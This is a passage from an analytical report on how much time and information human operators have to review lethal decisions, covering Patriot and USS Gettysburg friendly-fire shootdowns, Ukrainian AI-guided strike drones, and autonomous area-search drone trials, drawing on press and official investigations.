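The operators' job had also changed. As the software took over more of the work, they became monitors who had little to do for hours and then had to notice a rare error and rebuild their situation awareness in about a minute. People are very poor at this, and Hawley concludes that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that a badly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice, but he also admits that he no longer knows what adequate training would be. His account therefore offers little support for the view that a longer course would have solved the problem.

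He still wants automatic modes for some purposes, such as defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people approving each shot. He would require crews to learn from experience when to distrust the system, practise on difficult cases, and test the system while engineers can still change the design.

### Bode and Watts on "meaningless" control

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined accidents involving four of them, including Patriot. They call human control "meaningless" partly because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and partly because each upgrade has shrunk the operator's role a little without anyone openly deciding that it should. They argue that armed forces have come to treat this smaller role as normal, and that this could undermine United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons.

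They propose that an operator must understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is known to fail, and must be able to question the system's output. The operator should also be able to abort. The crew that fired on the Tornado fell short of this standard because it lacked the wider air picture and a warning about the software's weaknesses. The tactical director lacked more basic knowledge, since he did not realise what his own order would do.

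Bode and Watts's argument is weaker on how much time operators have. They write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto an engagement, citing a 2004 CBS News report, but they also quote the British inquiry's figure of one minute. They chose their four cases from accidents, so the cases cannot show how often operators catch machine errors that go unreported.

### Would better identification and training have been enough?

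Most of the official remedies did not give anyone more time. The Defense Science Board wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, and improve data links between air-defence systems. The Army, in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which the skills for following other air traffic had deteriorated. The British recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after take-off.

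This argument is strong for the Tornado, because the remedies did not depend on the soldiers in the control station thinking faster. The Ministry of Defence summary states that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the attack. A warning light would have told the Tornado's crew to follow the procedures for a failed IFF.

It is less certain that better identification would have saved the F/A-18. If the battery was tracking a missile that did not exist, a perfect IFF reply from White's aircraft would not have removed the false track. The reply might have helped if the software had instead misclassified the aircraft itself. A clearer procedure would have helped in either case, such as requiring batteries to leave automatic mode before their launchers came to ready, or using separate orders for preparing and firing.

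Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the software. He mainly blames how the Pentagon bought Patriot. Developers put off most testing with users until the design was nearly complete and too expensive to change. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

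Bode and Watts, by contrast, regard control at the moment of use as decisive. The Tornado case fits Ding's view better, because the broad missile profile, the missing codes and the silent IFF fault all predated the track. But the Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control over engagements, which it recognised would require new software and displays as well as training. Extra time would have done little to help the tactical director unless his screen had shown, or someone on the radio had told him, that the track might be false or that his order would fire a missile.

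The Army changed some of its training after 2003. Hawley reports that crews now practise on incidents like the two shootdowns and learn how to question the system's classifications. But courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still move on before they become truly proficient. He writes that the same kinds of incidents still occur when operational tests depart from the script.

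## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a human decision made on bad information

The captain of the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg knew he was deciding whether to fire, unlike the officer in the second Patriot shootdown, who did not realise his order would launch a missile. On 22 December 2024 his ship had spent hours defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. It then fired at two US F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two airmen ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed.

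A person decided to take each shot, which is the safeguard armed forces usually promise, but the Navy's investigators found both decisions wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the errors to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for stepping in when a colleague is making a mistake.

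### The timeline

Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier, and Gettysburg had joined it there on 18 December. The times below are in UTC and come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

| Time, 21 December (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman's aircraft set off to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
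| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network connecting ships and jets, is down |
| Not given | Gettysburg's crew labels two returning F/A-18s "unknown", then takes them for anti-ship cruise missiles; the captain decides to fire |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires two missiles, about a minute apart; a voice on the radio calls "Stop shooting at us" |
| About 23:30 | The officer running the strike group's watch first orders a stop |

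The row without a time matters most for human review. Press accounts of the investigation do not give the time of detection, when someone decided the jets were missiles, or how long the captain took. The Navy redacted the names of those involved, any punishments and many of the conclusions. In December 2025 it released reports on four mishaps during the carrier group's deployment, and the shootdown report was the most heavily redacted, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

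The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024) repeats an anonymous source's statement that the first jet was about ten miles from the carrier. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, would cover that distance in roughly a minute. A crew that believed the jet was a missile would have had less than a minute from that point to decide, because the interceptor also needs time to reach its target.

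The airmen had even less time to work out what was happening. The first crew assumed the missile was chasing a Houthi drone until it turned towards them. The second crew saw the first jet explode and then another missile turn towards them. Their pilot switched on the afterburners and told his colleague to wait "one more second" before ejecting. The motor burned out and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

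Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The press accounts don't explain why. Whatever prevented the shot may have been the only check that worked.

### Why the crew could not recognise its own jets

A friendly jet identifies itself to a ship mainly by answering the ship's IFF query and by reporting its own position over Link 16. Both were unreliable on Gettysburg. Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks. The IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, failed to display replies in Mode 5 (the successor to the encrypted mode that failed on the Tornado in 2003), or failed to match replies with radar data shared by other ships.

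Other sources of information were also weak that night. Gettysburg's crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar while its helicopter was landing, and restored full coverage only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft could have given a separate view from above, but it was having trouble with its radar.

The watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The fault made a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that working IFF equipment fails to show one friendly aircraft in 100. A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faulty equipment fails to show half of all friendly aircraft, a missing reply is only twice as likely from a missile.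 An operator therefore needs to know about the fault to judge what a missing reply means.

Observers on Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unknown contact flying towards the carrier would have seemed unlikely to be a friendly jet. The investigators blamed the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense reports that they also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, which is a form of automation bias.

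### A cruiser that had hardly worked with its carrier

Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The group also had fewer chances than planned to train together before the deployment. One strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise had lasted only two days, so the ships went through a list of tasks with no time to retry any that failed.

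Gettysburg did not help plan the strike on the Houthis, although it was responsible for defending the ships against any response. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and it did not reach every unit. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

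These details help explain how a crew could lose count of friendly aircraft. The reassignment changed which jets were in the air, what they were doing and when they would return. A crew that had worked with the air wing every day might have noticed that two jets were missing from the count, or known whom to ask.

### The minute between the two shots

Soon after the first launch, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then the radio call to stop shooting came in. Even so, the battle watch captain, the officer running the group's watch, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile had left the ship within about a minute.

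The War Zone reports that the crew was confused about what the ship was firing at and that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, but the published accounts don't establish which. A clearer radio channel or an alarm that nobody can miss would be the remedy if people didn't hear the calls, but a better radio would not have helped if they ignored them.

The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He would have had only a minute to learn of the first shot, realise it was a mistake and get an order through to Gettysburg. A standing rule, such as requiring the ship to stop firing whenever anyone reports hitting a friendly aircraft, could have worked faster. But under that rule, a mistaken report during a real attack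 would leave the carrier exposed.

### Which failures more seconds would have fixed

Task & Purpose quotes a finding that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". But information cannot help the person approving an attack if it stays on another ship or with someone who does not speak up. The captain had to decide with what his own team gave him, and the investigators found that he had "low situational awareness" and that the team was unable to help him regain it.

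More time would probably have helped most with the second shot. One or two more minutes would have let the radio call and the lawyer's observation reach the captain, if someone had passed them on. More time might also have helped with the first shot, because the main radar had only recently returned to full coverage and a longer track would have shown more of the jet's speed and course. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" indicated friendly aircraft but does not list them. Speed may well have been one, since a jet preparing to land on a carrier normally flies much more slowly than a cruise missile.

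With an extra half-minute, the crew could also have asked the carrier whether all its jets were aboard. But they might not have thought to ask, because they believed they already knew the answer. The reply might also have been unreliable, since the carrier and the cruiser were giving the aircrews conflicting information that night.

An operator who waited a few more seconds would still have seen an unknown contact, now closer to the carrier and apparently more dangerous, because the IFF equipment was faulty and nobody had told the new watch. The crew needed the warning about IFF at the change of watch and the flight plan before the strike, hours before they had to decide whether to fire.

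The role of fatigue is less clear. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* notes that the group had spent several hours fighting off missiles and drones. A Business Insider article republished by Ubiratã Online reports that tiredness may have played a part and that there was some confusion over whether the attack had ended. Tired people may take longer to reach the same judgment, so more time would have helped somewhat. A firm announcement that the attack was over would have helped more, because it would have given the crew less reason to expect a missile.

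### The finding against the captain, and the repairs

The investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. But they found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

The investigators faulted the captain for more than his actions in the last minute. They thought he had been in a position to understand and reduce the risks from the ship's faulty equipment and poorly prepared watch. That is a fair standard for a captain who had days to act. Their judgment of what he should have seen that night is less convincing, because a list of every clue, compiled months later, makes the answer look easier than it was. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe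 and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group from its equipment and lack of proficiency.

The Navy replaced the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the redacted report does not state whether the Navy removed him for cause. Officials said they had taken "accountability actions" but refused to publish them.

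The Navy found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. Officials told reporters in December 2025 that since the shootdown they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that connects a ship's sensors and weapons, and had started 15 training initiatives. They said the software repairs were still under way. This work should make the information on a captain's screen more reliable, but it won't give him more time once a missile is coming.

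### Friendly fire over Kuwait, and a missed drone at Tower 22

A German warship made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in February 2024, when it targeted a US Reaper drone. According to the Business Insider article, its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, so a technical fault rather than human review prevented the loss.

In March 2026, during Iran's attacks on Kuwait, friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters. Early reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to Iranian drones. If those reports were correct, a person again chose the target. Only an inquiry could establish whether the pilot was short of time, had not been told where the American jets were, or misread what he saw.

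Demanding more evidence before anyone fires can prevent such losses, but with the same sensors and crew, it also lets more real attackers through. Better information can reduce both kinds of error.

The opposite error killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. According to Iran Times, an intelligence report warned about 90 minutes before the attack that militias were discussing strikes on US forces, and the base's second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. The radar then picked up an unknown object heading for the base. Nobody judged it a threat, and the drone exploded in the living quarters four minutes later.

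Four minutes is probably several times what Gettysburg's crew had. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the Army's investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", although the troops on watch told them they had not seen the drone on their screens. According to a news account quoted by the conservative site RedState in *Investigation of Drone Attack on US Base in Jordan Reveals Complacency* (2025), the team and its surveillance camera were following a friendly drone as it landed.

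The watch team also had few ways to act on a correct judgment. Four months earlier, Army commanders had denied the base a system for shooting down drones and a better radar, according to Responsible Statecraft. That left only electronic equipment for disabling drones or pushing them off course. But the team could still have ordered everyone to take cover. That order requires much less certainty than firing a missile, because people would have lost only some sleep if the unknown object had turned out to be friendly.

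## Ukrainian strike drones that finish an attack after the radio link fails

Unlike the crew of Gettysburg, who thought a missile was coming at them, a Ukrainian drone pilot attacking a Russian truck seldom faces such a threat and can often circle for another look. The pilot's time runs short mainly because Russian forces jam the radio link. Once the link is lost, nobody can steer the drone or call it off.

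Most Ukrainian strike drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from the nose camera. If jamming blocks the video or the pilot's commands, an ordinary FPV drone usually crashes, but one with terminal guidance can still hit the target.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, and jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones sent to attack the site. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. The pilot, Lipa, pointed its camera at one building. His navigator, Bober, checked the imagery, then a digital map, and agreed it was the right one. Lipa flipped a switch and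 the drone dived. It lost contact with the two men on the way down, kept correcting its course, and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but it was unclear whether any soldiers were harmed.

Two people examined the target and had time to reject it before Lipa flipped the switch. They could no longer intervene once the link failed.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

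CSIS describes the full sequence for operating VGI-9, which drone makers called one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine. The crew first enters a PIN code, so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. The pilot then flies by hand, watching the video and two readings of signal quality. If the readings show heavy jamming, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

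Near the target, an enlarged inset in the corner of the screen helps the pilot identify it. The pilot marks the target and activates the lock, after which the onboard computer flies the drone. While the link works, the pilot can still make small adjustments to the aim, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone continues to the point the pilot marked.

A cheaper module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law works similarly. The pilot flips one switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network redraws the truck's outline as it moves.

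### What the software recognises and what it only tracks

The simplest guidance software stores a patch of the picture and steers towards wherever that patch moves next, without recognising what it shows. The pilot can lock on to any object on the screen, whether a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. During a test flight that The New York Times watched, the software briefly offered the pilot a lock on the van he was sitting in.

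Software that tracks a target as a patch of pixels can easily lose a truck that drives into shade or behind branches. Newer software also recognizes objects, so it can find the truck again when the light changes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, counts this among the biggest changes in his product. The ZIR module also sorts objects into types, including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks.

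These types describe what an object looks like, not who is using it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person, but that the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". Armies also use ordinary vans, and *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) includes a picture of one just before impact. Recognition makes a drone more likely to reach the object the pilot marked, but it does not check whether the pilot should have marked it.

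### How long the pilot can still abort

In March 2025 the software typically flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. By that summer NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian developer, had extended its module's range from 400 to 2,000 metres. CSIS reports that portable jammers around valuable Russian equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres.

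The table assumes that the drone flies at an illustrative speed of 20 metres a second and that a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 300 metres from the target.

| Distance at lock-on | Time from lock-on to impact | Time in which the pilot can still abort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 seconds | None |
| 500 m | 25 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 m | 50 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2,000 m | 100 seconds | 85 seconds |

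At 100 metres the drone is deep inside the jammed area, so the pilot would have had to lock on sooner. In the other three rows, nobody can stop the drone during the last 15 seconds. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, which further shorten the time available to abort. A diving drone may lose contact even without jamming, because a hill or building can block the signal as it descends.

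Russia also has larger jammers that cover much wider areas, and one of these could cut the link a second after lock-on, whatever the distance. The pilot can't know beforehand how many of the seconds in the right-hand column will be available, so lock-on is usually the last dependable chance for human review.

A pilot can abort an attack while the radio link is up. In NORDA's test, the pilot, Janusz, locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, let it dive almost to the windshield, then took over and turned it away. He repeated this from a greater height. But the test took place in daylight and without jamming, and Janusz knew in advance that he was going to abort, whereas a pilot in combat would first have to notice a reason to abort.

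### What the pilot can see at lock-on

Locking on from farther away leaves more time to abort but gives the pilot a less detailed picture to judge. Suppose a cheap camera has a 90-degree view and a picture 720 pixels wide. At 1,000 metres, the view is 2 km across, and a seven-metre truck takes up two or three pixels. The truck takes up five pixels at 500 metres and 25 at 100 metres, where a person standing next to it is about two pixels wide. Enlarging the picture adds no detail.

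Reported recognition ranges differ, perhaps because cameras vary a lot. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

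A jammer next to the target cuts the radio link in the last few seconds, when the pilot would get the best view of the target. A careful crew therefore needs other evidence before lock-on, such as the surveillance report and the map that Lipa and Bober had.

Crews often have time to review a target before locking on. A pilot can wait outside a small jammer's reach for as long as the battery lasts, and a drone lost by waiting too long costs little compared with most weapons. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module cost $448 in September 2025. Unless jamming covers the whole area, a crew that locks on to a parked truck after a two-second look has chosen to act that quickly.

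### What can go wrong after lock-on

The lock can shift to another object. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then veer off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The software could equally have switched to an ambulance if one had been parked nearby. The manufacturer quoted in May 2025 said that Ukrainian drones also had trouble following moving targets.

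A civilian can also enter the area after the pilot locks on. In the 25 seconds after a lock at 500 metres, someone on foot covers about 35 metres, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 350 metres. The pilot would have to check the road in both directions before locking on, but a zoomed-in picture of the target shows too little of the road.

A soldier may surrender after the pilot has locked on. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, but ZIR's target types still class a soldier with raised hands as "infantry". Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that the software can lock on to individual people as well as vehicles. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier in his position may have no way to surrender except by signaling to a drone's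 camera, and the pilot can't see the signal if the link has failed.

The risks to civilians and surrendering soldiers are inferred from how the software works, not from reported cases. A case would be hard to prove, because the jamming that prevents the operator from aborting the attack also cuts off the drone's video. Investigators would need a witness or footage from a second drone.

Developers are also trying to put much more time between lock-on and impact. In a demonstration in western Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without the operators intervening. The Kyiv Independent writes that this method could extend last-mile targeting to 100 km or more. At 20 metres a second, a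 drone would take 83 minutes to fly 100 km, and someone else could be driving the car by the time it arrived.

### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones contracted that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number of AI-guided drones might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

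By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units, according to The New York Times. The software firm Auterion promised another 33,000 guidance kits by the same date under a Pentagon contract, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. The two figures together are far below the roughly one million drones implied by Bondar's estimate, but other companies were also selling modules. Even so, The New York Times reported that drones under full human control were "far more abundant".

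Deliveries grew in 2026. In July, Auterion (2026) announced that it and the drone maker Skyfall had begun delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with terminal guidance. Germany is paying for them, according to Janes (2026). According to a defence source cited by Rozouvan (2026), Ukraine also fired more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, and most of those strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet is a larger drone with a range of over 200 km, and Ukraine fired as many in those three months as the whole 2024 order contained.

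On 1 December 2026, The Fourth Law announced a merger with the camera maker Odd Systems. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two companies' cameras and autonomy modules are on "hundreds of thousands" of drones and that more than 70 military units use the autonomy systems. The drone figure is the largest count but also the vaguest, because it includes drones that may have only a camera. Ukraine's industry can now make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), so even half a million guided drones would be only about 6% of one year's capacity. In September 2025 Azhnyuk had expected most drones at the front to have such systems within six to nine months, but these counts are too small to show that he was right.

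### How often they hit

CSIS reports that guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It describes this as three to four times better, although its ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to eight times. The improvement would be smaller for highly skilled pilots, about 1.4 to 2.7 times, because CSIS puts their success rate without guidance at 30–50%.

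Other figures come from people selling the product. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. Elsewhere he put the improvement at two to four times. But a captain who introduces new technology in the Khartia Brigade told The New York Times, as did other technicians, that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be true if guidance helps most where jamming is heavy or the pilot is new.

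In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry reported that it had run its own tests of guidance modules from seven companies against moving ground targets and had recommended six for purchase (Шподарева, 2026, *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*). These tests are better evidence than a company's own figures that the software can now follow a moving vehicle, but they don't show how often it would hit one in combat.

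A hit rate measures only how often drones reach the targets their pilots marked, so destroying a farmer's truck counts as a hit if the pilot marked it.

### The case for guidance and the case against

Developers argue that a constant radio link is impossible near a well-defended target, so requiring one would effectively ban attacking it with radio-controlled drones. Nazar Bigun, a physicist who co-founded NORDA, started work on guidance after front-line pilots reported falling success rates. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said that Ukraine must quickly field large numbers of AI-powered drones or risk defeat. Developers can also point out that a person still picks the target, and that a drone that reaches its target does not come down somewhere else still armed.

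Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign objects to drones that choose their own targets, which he calls "a moral line that should not be crossed". Lipa did not cross it, because he and Bober selected the building themselves. Humanitarians and many technologists have long wanted a broader safeguard, which The New York Times describes as a trained person approving every target, ideally with the power to abort each strike. With terminal guidance, a person still approves the target but cannot abort the strike once the link fails.

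Armies already accept that they cannot recall an artillery shell once they fire it. A drone crew that cannot abort for fifteen seconds gives up less control than that, provided that it treats lock-on as the moment of firing and finishes its checks first.

CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, and Litnarovych cites data that AI-assisted targeting can make even inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. The software replaces flying skill that used to take many hours of practice. It helps a beginner hit the target he marks, but it doesn't give him experience in deciding what to mark. Armies could use some of the saved training time to teach target selection.

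Bigun told The New York Times, "I think we created the monster," and said he was not sure where it would go.

### Keeping the link with a fibre-optic cable

A drone can also unwind a thin glass fibre behind it. Video and commands travel along the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last second. Russia began using fibre-guided drones widely in mid-2024, while its guidance software was still unreliable, and Ukraine had to catch up. By September 2026, they made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

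That figure weakens the developers' claim that a constant link is impossible. For much of the National Guard's work, a cable provides one.

The cable has drawbacks. The drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less weight for explosives or batteries. The fibre can snag on trees or break, and then the pilot loses both video and control. Sharp turns are riskier with a line trailing behind, and a fibre left across a field may lead the enemy back towards the pilot. The cable must also be long enough to reach the target. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, describes a plan for Ukrainian drone units to control a "kill zone" 10 to 15 km deep, and the pilot needs extra cable to sit some way behind the front.

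Within that distance, a commander who expects civilians near the target has good reason to choose a cable drone, even though its warhead is smaller. Terminal guidance is better suited to an isolated tank surrounded by jammers, because little is likely to change in the last 15 seconds. A cable drone could also carry guidance software, but if the fibre broke after lock-on, the pilot would again be unable to abort.

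No such cable reaches the targets of Ukraine's long-range drones. When CSIS studied the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, pilots still flew most final approaches by hand. By June 2026 the defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). One Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he usually receives 15 to 20 pages on the target and route before a mission, including satellite imagery and a minute-by-minute plan. Because a refinery doesn't move, analysts can do most of the human review before launch, when they aren't limited to seconds.

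The Hornet drone attacks targets such as supply trucks on roads 100 km behind the front, and a truck may be gone by the time the drone arrives. An analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says that the Hornet can select its own target. If it does, there may be no pilot-marked target to review.

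## Drones that search for their own targets in an area set before launch

With terminal guidance, a pilot chooses the target and software finishes the attack. In a more autonomous design, people give the drone an area to search and a description of what to attack, and the software chooses the target. Nobody reviews that choice, so any human review has to happen before launch.

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told the magazine New Scientist that a Ukrainian military unit had tried such drones in combat about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts the interview.

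### The test near Chasiv Yar

The unit launched ten quadcopters with a setting called "Terminator mode". They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began searching for targets on their own, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. Kokhanovskyy said the unit had no connection to the drones or video from them, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones later went to the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

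A count of three targets for ten drones doesn't show what happened to each drone. Several may have hit the same truck, and others may have crashed or found nothing. The unit could judge only from what was left on the ground, and a burnt-out truck shows little about who was driving it.

This account comes entirely from one person in the industry, Kokhanovskyy, who said he was not present at the test, according to glavnoe.in.ua. Kyiv has not confirmed the account. The date is also uncertain, since Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, but glavnoe.in.ua places it during counteroffensive operations, which fits the summer of 2023 better. Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?*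 (2026). But he also volunteered, though it does not help his sales, that "we never implemented it more widely".

One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily, but the military may equally have stopped for legal or political reasons.

Ukraine officially says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this rule would ban the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys in the tens of thousands, so it presumably concerns who chooses the target.

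The policy may be loosening. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

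Roman Svitan, a flight instructor and military commentator, describes a somewhat different weapon in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. He says "Terminator" is software that switches on when a drone loses its link, well beyond Ukrainian positions. If he is right, a pilot can still review the target unless Russian jamming has cut the link.

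### The Swedish trial

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The drone was an ALMA, made by BAE Systems, with software from the Swedish startup Scaleout. Шподарева reports that people defined the mission and pressed the button that started it. They kept a pilot on standby and a radio link open throughout, but the pilot never stepped in.

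The technology press described the trial in different ways in September. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes the drone as needing no human input or outside communications, while Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that it relied on a map drawn by a person. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the drone had the link but did not need it to choose its target.

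The standby pilot was nominally a human on the loop. This amounted to human review only if the pilot could see enough of the drone's target selection and had enough seconds left to overrule it, and the press reports include neither detail. The drones near Chasiv Yar had no standby pilot, so humans were out of the loop from the moment the search began.

A closed range also makes target selection much easier. If every object there is a legitimate target, the worst mistake the software can make in choosing is to attack a less valuable one first. On a public road, the top-ranked object might be a civilian bus, because ranking objects by value doesn't establish that any of them is a lawful target.

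BAE's press release about the event, a three-day demonstration for about 20 startups and technology companies, did not mention the strike. Scaleout has published an engineering account of testing an autonomous drone at Karlskoga, at −18 °C and over a range of 5 km. The drone's target types included missile launchers and command vehicles. The account names a different drone, the Airolit S1, so it may describe another flight.

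### What people can fix before launch

Besides area, duration and target type, pre-launch limits can cap the number of attacks and set conditions for aborting. Each limit works only if the drone can detect on its own that it has reached that limit.

An area limit is a boundary on a map, and a drone can stay within it only if it can determine its own position. Satellite navigation is often jammed near the front, so some drones estimate their position by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. If that estimate is wrong by 300 metres, the search area shifts by 300 metres and may take in a village just outside the intended boundary. Staff therefore need to leave a margin when they draw the boundary. Svitan's condition, that the mode starts only well past Ukrainian positions, is an area limit of a kind, but it protects Ukrainian soldiers and not civilians on the other side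 of the front.

A time limit is the most dependable of these, since it needs only a clock. The battery also limits how long the drone can search. Svitan says the drone spends almost all its energy on the mission and cannot return. But the battery may last longer than the last check of the area stays valid, so a careful commander would often set a timer to end the search before the battery runs out.

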